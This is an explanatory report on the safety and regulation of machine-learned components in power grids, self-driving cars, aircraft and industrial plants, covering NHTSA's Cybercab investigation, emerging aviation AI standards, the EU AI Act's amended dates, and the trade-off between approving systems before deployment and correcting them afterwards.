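A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power even if everyone acts correctly on it. Some power stations take hours to start, so operators schedule them the day before, with a reserve to cover forecast errors. Suppose ten regions each have a forecast that is typically wrong by 300 MW, and the operator keeps 2,000 MW in reserve. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about 300 × √10, or 950 MW, which the reserve easily covers.

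Now suppose that all ten regions use the same learned model, which was trained on mild winters and underestimates demand in extreme cold. The errors are then all in the same direction and add up to 3,000 MW. The operator is 1,000 MW short and has to disconnect customers during the coldest weather, when losing heating is most dangerous.

Bad advice can remove a safety margin without anyone noticing. Suppose one of the three parallel lines in the earlier example is out of service, but the advisory tool's map still includes it. The total load is now 150 MW, and an operator asks whether it can rise to 160 MW. The tool calculates 53 MW per line, or 80 MW after the loss of one, and recommends the increase. But only two lines are working, so each carries 80 MW after the increase. If either trips, the other will have to carry 160 MW and will trip too.

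MISO's state estimator had the same kind of error in its map in 2003, but its results did not match the measurements, which showed that something was wrong. A learned tool may instead give a plausible answer for the wrong map. Engineers can add a check against measured flows, which in this example would show 75 MW on a line where the tool expected 50.

The simulator that checks the advice can also be wrong. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build learned simulators, held because conventional ones are too slow for the number of situations operators now need to check. If a learned simulator's training data had the same gap as the learned adviser's, it could show the adviser's mistake as safe. A slower physical simulation of the few actions the adviser recommends would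 be a more independent check.

### Fewer blackouts or new ones?

Learned tools could prevent blackouts by finding a remedy faster than a person can. They could also test more combinations of failures in advance, which matters more as wind and solar power make flows less predictable. The evidence for these benefits comes from simulations, and in the 2026 competition a controller without learning also did well. None of the studies described here measured whether a learned tool reduced blackouts on a real grid.

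The safety benefit also depends on how operators use the tools. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that getting more capacity from existing lines is cheaper and faster than building new ones. In the three-line example, a controller that could reliably remove 20 MW of demand within seconds of a failure would let the operator carry 180 MW instead of 160. But the city would then keep its power after a line failure only if the controller worked, whereas at 160 MW it keeps its power even if nobody does anything. If a line fails once a year and the controller fails to respond once in 100 times, the city will have a blackout about once a century from a cause that the N-1 rule had eliminated. A society might accept that in exchange for cheaper electricity, but the tool would have made the grid less reliable.

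The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warns that a wrong recommendation from an AI system could cause power cuts or worse, though this warning is not based on a documented blackout. The best historical evidence that systems can share an error is the failure of FirstEnergy's backup server, which ran conventional software. Errors could also spread through learned tools if several operators bought the same model or if neighbouring control rooms relied on the same forecast.

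The concern that operators will get out of practice, which also applies at Yokkaichi, is plausible but has even less direct evidence. The FirstEnergy operators depended on their tool so strongly that they trusted its silent alarms over a phone call, but this does not show that automation had made them less skilled. Researchers could test whether automation reduces skill by having operators handle simulated emergencies without the tool, before and after a year of using it.

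The 2021 competition tried to keep people involved by requiring agents to warn an operator before they lost control. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), a warning counted only if it came between an hour and ten minutes before a blackout, because a later one would leave a person no time to study the problem. Agents could save up at most three warnings at a time, to represent the operator's limited attention. Under these rules, a person may get as little as ten minutes to solve a problem that the agent could not. Operators would need regular practice to do that, and they get less of it when they have a good assistant.

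## What regulators require before and after deployment

An aviation regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government usually steps in only when something seems wrong with cars already on the road. Both approaches have gaps for learned components. Aviation authorities have not yet agreed how to approve a trained network for the most critical functions, and the United States has no federal standard for how well a self-driving car must drive.

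### How a US recall investigation works

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, can demand a recall on two grounds. Either the vehicle breaks one of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors, or it has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Because no standard covers the overall competence of driving software, NHTSA normally has to treat a driving error as a defect, and most of the evidence for a defect comes from the road. A defect investigation can go through five stages:

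1. NHTSA's staff look for patterns in complaints, crash reports and data from manufacturers.
2. In a preliminary evaluation, they ask the manufacturer for records and decide whether the problem deserves more work.
3. In an engineering analysis, they study the suspected fault in detail, sometimes with tests of their own.
4. If they find a defect, they ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.
5. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court.

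Few cases reach the last stage, because manufacturers usually recall their vehicles first, as Waymo did over school buses. The early stages can still be slow. NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility took 17 months to move from the second stage to the third.

### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is an audit query, a review of the technical data and reasoning behind a company's certification, so NHTSA did not have to wait for a crash to open it.

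Some vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet them can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received one in July. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA is investigating how far this certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply. Tesla might argue, for example, that a rule about the driver's mirrors has no meaning in a car without a driver.

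An exemption lets a manufacturer deploy at most 2,500 such vehicles a year. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies, and a court may eventually have to decide. NHTSA is rewriting the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove these barriers and may disagree only about how fast.

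Neither route tests the driving software. In the Zoox case, NHTSA took the view that an exemption decision must concern the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. In Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, said this would help Tesla certify its own vehicles because it removes the question of how well the camera-only system drives. NHTSA could therefore find the Cybercab fully compliant without learning whether it can detect a pedestrian in low sun. Passengers could not brake or steer to avoid a pedestrian the system missed, because the car has no steering wheel or brake pedal.

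The limit of 2,500 vehicles also restricts how many new cars can carry the same faulty program before anyone discovers the fault. Federal law sets no such limit for a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles, although states can add their own restrictions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless services.

### Why aviation's software standards do not fit a trained network

Aircraft makers usually follow the DO-178C standard for software. Engineers start with what a function must do, break this down into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. Reviewers then trace every piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one may do something unintended. They also check that the tests exercise all the code.

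A trained network can pass these checks without being safe. The faulty formula for the water tank in the first section, which reopened the valve when the tank was nearly full, can be written as a network with two units:

u = max(0, 80 − L) + 2 max(0, L − 80)

The safe formula is the same with 0 in place of the 2. Both networks run on the same few lines of code, which multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A reviewer can trace every line to the requirement "run the network". In a test at L = 50, the first unit receives 30 and the second −30, which exercises every line and both outcomes of the max function. The valve correctly opens 30 per cent. But the 2, which would flood the tank, does not affect the result of this test and cannot be traced to any requirement.

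A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on this problem since 2019. In a presentation titled *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee told the FAA that existing standards assume humans make designs for other humans, whereas a machine produces a neural network's detailed design, which cannot be traced directly to the function's requirements.

### The planned aviation standard

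ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, would add a process for the machine-learned part and keep the existing standards for the rest of the system. Developers would define the model and its data processing as a single unit, set requirements for its performance and training data, and then verify the unit as a whole. They would need evidence in proportion to how dangerous a failure could be.

The 2025 draft of the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model may not continue learning in service. It excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the valve controller at Yokkaichi. It also covers software only up to assurance level C, for software whose failure would be "major". The scale runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The ACAS Xu networks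 learned from a table of known scores, so the draft would allow the method, but developers normally build collision-avoidance software for airliners to level B, which is above the draft's limit.

This limit is a sensible precaution, but it relies on a correct hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A learned function whose failures were rated no worse than that would fall within the limit even if it could, like MCAS, bring down an airliner.

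The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

### What EASA proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules that would cover a wider range of aviation, including air traffic management. It sorts systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software acts under human oversight, and Level 3 software works with little or no human involvement during operation. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2.

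Under this proposal, developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. They would also have to keep the data sets independent of one another, trace where the data came from, and monitor the system in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical a learned function may be and forbid learning during operation. Engineers would retrain a model on the ground and put the new version through a controlled change process.

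This would probably have been enough for the water tank, because an engineer who wrote down "any level from 0 to 100 per cent" and compared it with records that stop at 80 would have noticed the gap. A camera is harder, because the developer has to think of glare, dust and every other relevant condition before anyone can check whether the data contain enough of each.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions. Taken literally, the second demand would exclude most large networks from these functions. EASA instead asks how much explanation each use needs. But EASA (2026) also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic. Asking that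 about MCAS would have exposed the weakness in Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to it within about four seconds.

None of this is in force yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was due in 2026. In June EASA proposed guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

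### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These can include safety components, which the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines as components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A safety component can be high-risk because it belongs to a product, such as a lift, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside body to assess its safety. It can also be high-risk because it helps to run critical infrastructure, which means road traffic, critical digital services, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

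On a plain reading of the amended Act, learned components would fall under these rules:

| Learned component | Rules |
|---|---|
| Pressure monitor that protects a water network | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| Shutdown device on a pressure vessel that needs outside assessment | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency braking on a forklift | Machinery rules, with AI requirements to be added |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Vehicle-approval rules |
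| Collision avoidance in an aircraft | Aviation rules |

It is less clear whether a program that runs a grid counts as a safety component. An explanatory passage in the Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. By that description, a learned alarm would count, but a learned program that does the grid's everyday switching might not, even though its mistakes could black out a city. The wording about failures that endanger people suggests that the switching program would count. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and operators of such programs will need a clear answer. Chemical plants are not on the list of infrastructure, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would come under the Act only if it were a safety component of a regulated product.

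The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use relevant and representative training data, document the design, and build in automatic logging. It must also make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which technical standards are supposed to define. The supplier must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

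Under European rules, the supplier of a learned component for critical infrastructure, such as a water network, checks its own compliance without an outside body. This is closer to the American rules for cars than to those for aircraft, although the supplier must produce much more evidence about the software than a carmaker does.

### How the 2026 amendment changed the dates

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. The standards were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the infrastructure date by 16 months and the product date by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original infrastructure deadline.

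According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a learned safety monitor in November 2027 could therefore use it for decades without meeting the requirements, and would have a reason to avoid improving it.

The amendment removes machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly, because manufacturers had complained about meeting two overlapping laws. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves a gap in the meantime. Its example is a forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that would explain why.

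The gap exists but is smaller than the unions suggest. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says that the general safety requirements still apply and that manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. The unions reply that standards cannot create legal duties, only explain how to meet them.

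The EU's AI Act already treated cars, trains and aircraft separately. It mostly obliges EU authorities to include its requirements when they write the rules for each of these sectors. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, presents NPA 2025-07, a proposed rule change, as its response. This approach avoids two approvals for one aircraft, but protection depends on how quickly each sector's regulators act.

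### Standards and draft laws for cars

European carmakers need approval before they sell a new model. The approval rules come partly from a United Nations forum. In January 2026 one of its working parties endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. The draft would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Authorities would also audit the company's safety management and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to report how the vehicle performs in service. A parallel text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

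The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would also require a safety case for automated vehicles and raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026, but the old limit still applied in September. A safety case may reveal a fault before release, but under the higher limit, any fault it missed could reach up to 36 times as many vehicles.

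ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Older car standards deal separately with parts that break and with systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation. The new document extends both ideas to artificial intelligence. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole car, set requirements for the data, look for the causes of wrong outputs, and keep checking the model after release. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. It sets no maximum error rate, so two companies could both follow it and release cars with very different chances of missing a pedestrian.

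### Advice for plants and grids

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology here means the computers that run physical equipment, such as those in power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks specific to AI, consider whether a simpler tool would do the job, define who is responsible for the system, keep people in charge, and have a safe way to continue if the software fails.

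The agencies write that large language models, such as those behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. A language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, and an operator cannot reliably tell from the wording. It may still help with searching a maintenance manual, as long as someone checks the answer before acting on it.

The guidance is not binding, and it deals more with security than with proving how often a controller fails. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an older industrial standard that defines the safety integrity levels from the first section, recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. The arrangement at Yokkaichi, which has conventional interlocks, is consistent with that recommendation.

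### Before or after?

If a new system is safer than the old one, people die during the approval process whom it would have saved. On the figures given earlier for Waymo, a fleet driving 40 million miles a week would save about 37 lives a year compared with human drivers, so a two-year review would mean about 74 more deaths. Such delays do occur in aviation. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* quotes the chair of a House subcommittee complaining in December 2025 that no electric air taxi had yet received US design approval.

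The opposite objection is that correction after deployment uses injured people as its detectors. Its cost depends on how many die before the regulator and the company understand the fault. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious fault that a review would find, and K the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause before its correction. The review saves lives on balance if pK is greater than the 74 lives lost by waiting:

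| Deaths before correction (K) | Review saves lives if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 100 | 74% |
| 300 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 2.5% |

Releasing the cars early is clearly better if each fault is discovered through an accident that kills one person. But if the first accident can kill hundreds, even a modest chance, p, that a review finds the fault beforehand justifies the delay. Nobody knows p for a real system, and a review would miss the fault if its tests had the same gap as the training data.

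The harm done by waiting also varies. The controller at Yokkaichi saves steam, so a delay there wastes money and adds some emissions but causes hardly any deaths. Airliners are already so safe that a learned system could prevent few deaths. The case for early release is strongest for cars, because human drivers kill many people and a single crash seldom kills more than a few.

Correction after deployment works best when a fault causes many harmless incidents before a fatal one. Waymo had received 12 citations for passing school buses before its recall, and no child had been hurt. A fault that appears only in a rare emergency may give no such warning. Regulators also need reliable data to notice the warnings that do occur. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey argued that Tesla's safety statistics appeared misleading and incomplete and had exposed dangerous gaps in the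 data the agency collects.

Prior approval has failed too. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before either crash, and regulators grounded it only after the second. Approval can also delay repairs. Waymo corrected its whole fleet in 12 days, but if every retrained network needed a new approval, a known fault could stay in service for months while the regulator checked that the new network didn't have a worse fault.

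A regulator can get some of the benefit of both approaches by approving a small fleet first and letting it grow as evidence accumulates. Like the staged updates described earlier, this reduces K for faults that many cars share. China used this kind of control when it stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan stoppage. Limiting numbers helps much less with a chemical plant beside a town, because one plant can kill thousands of people the first time it fails.
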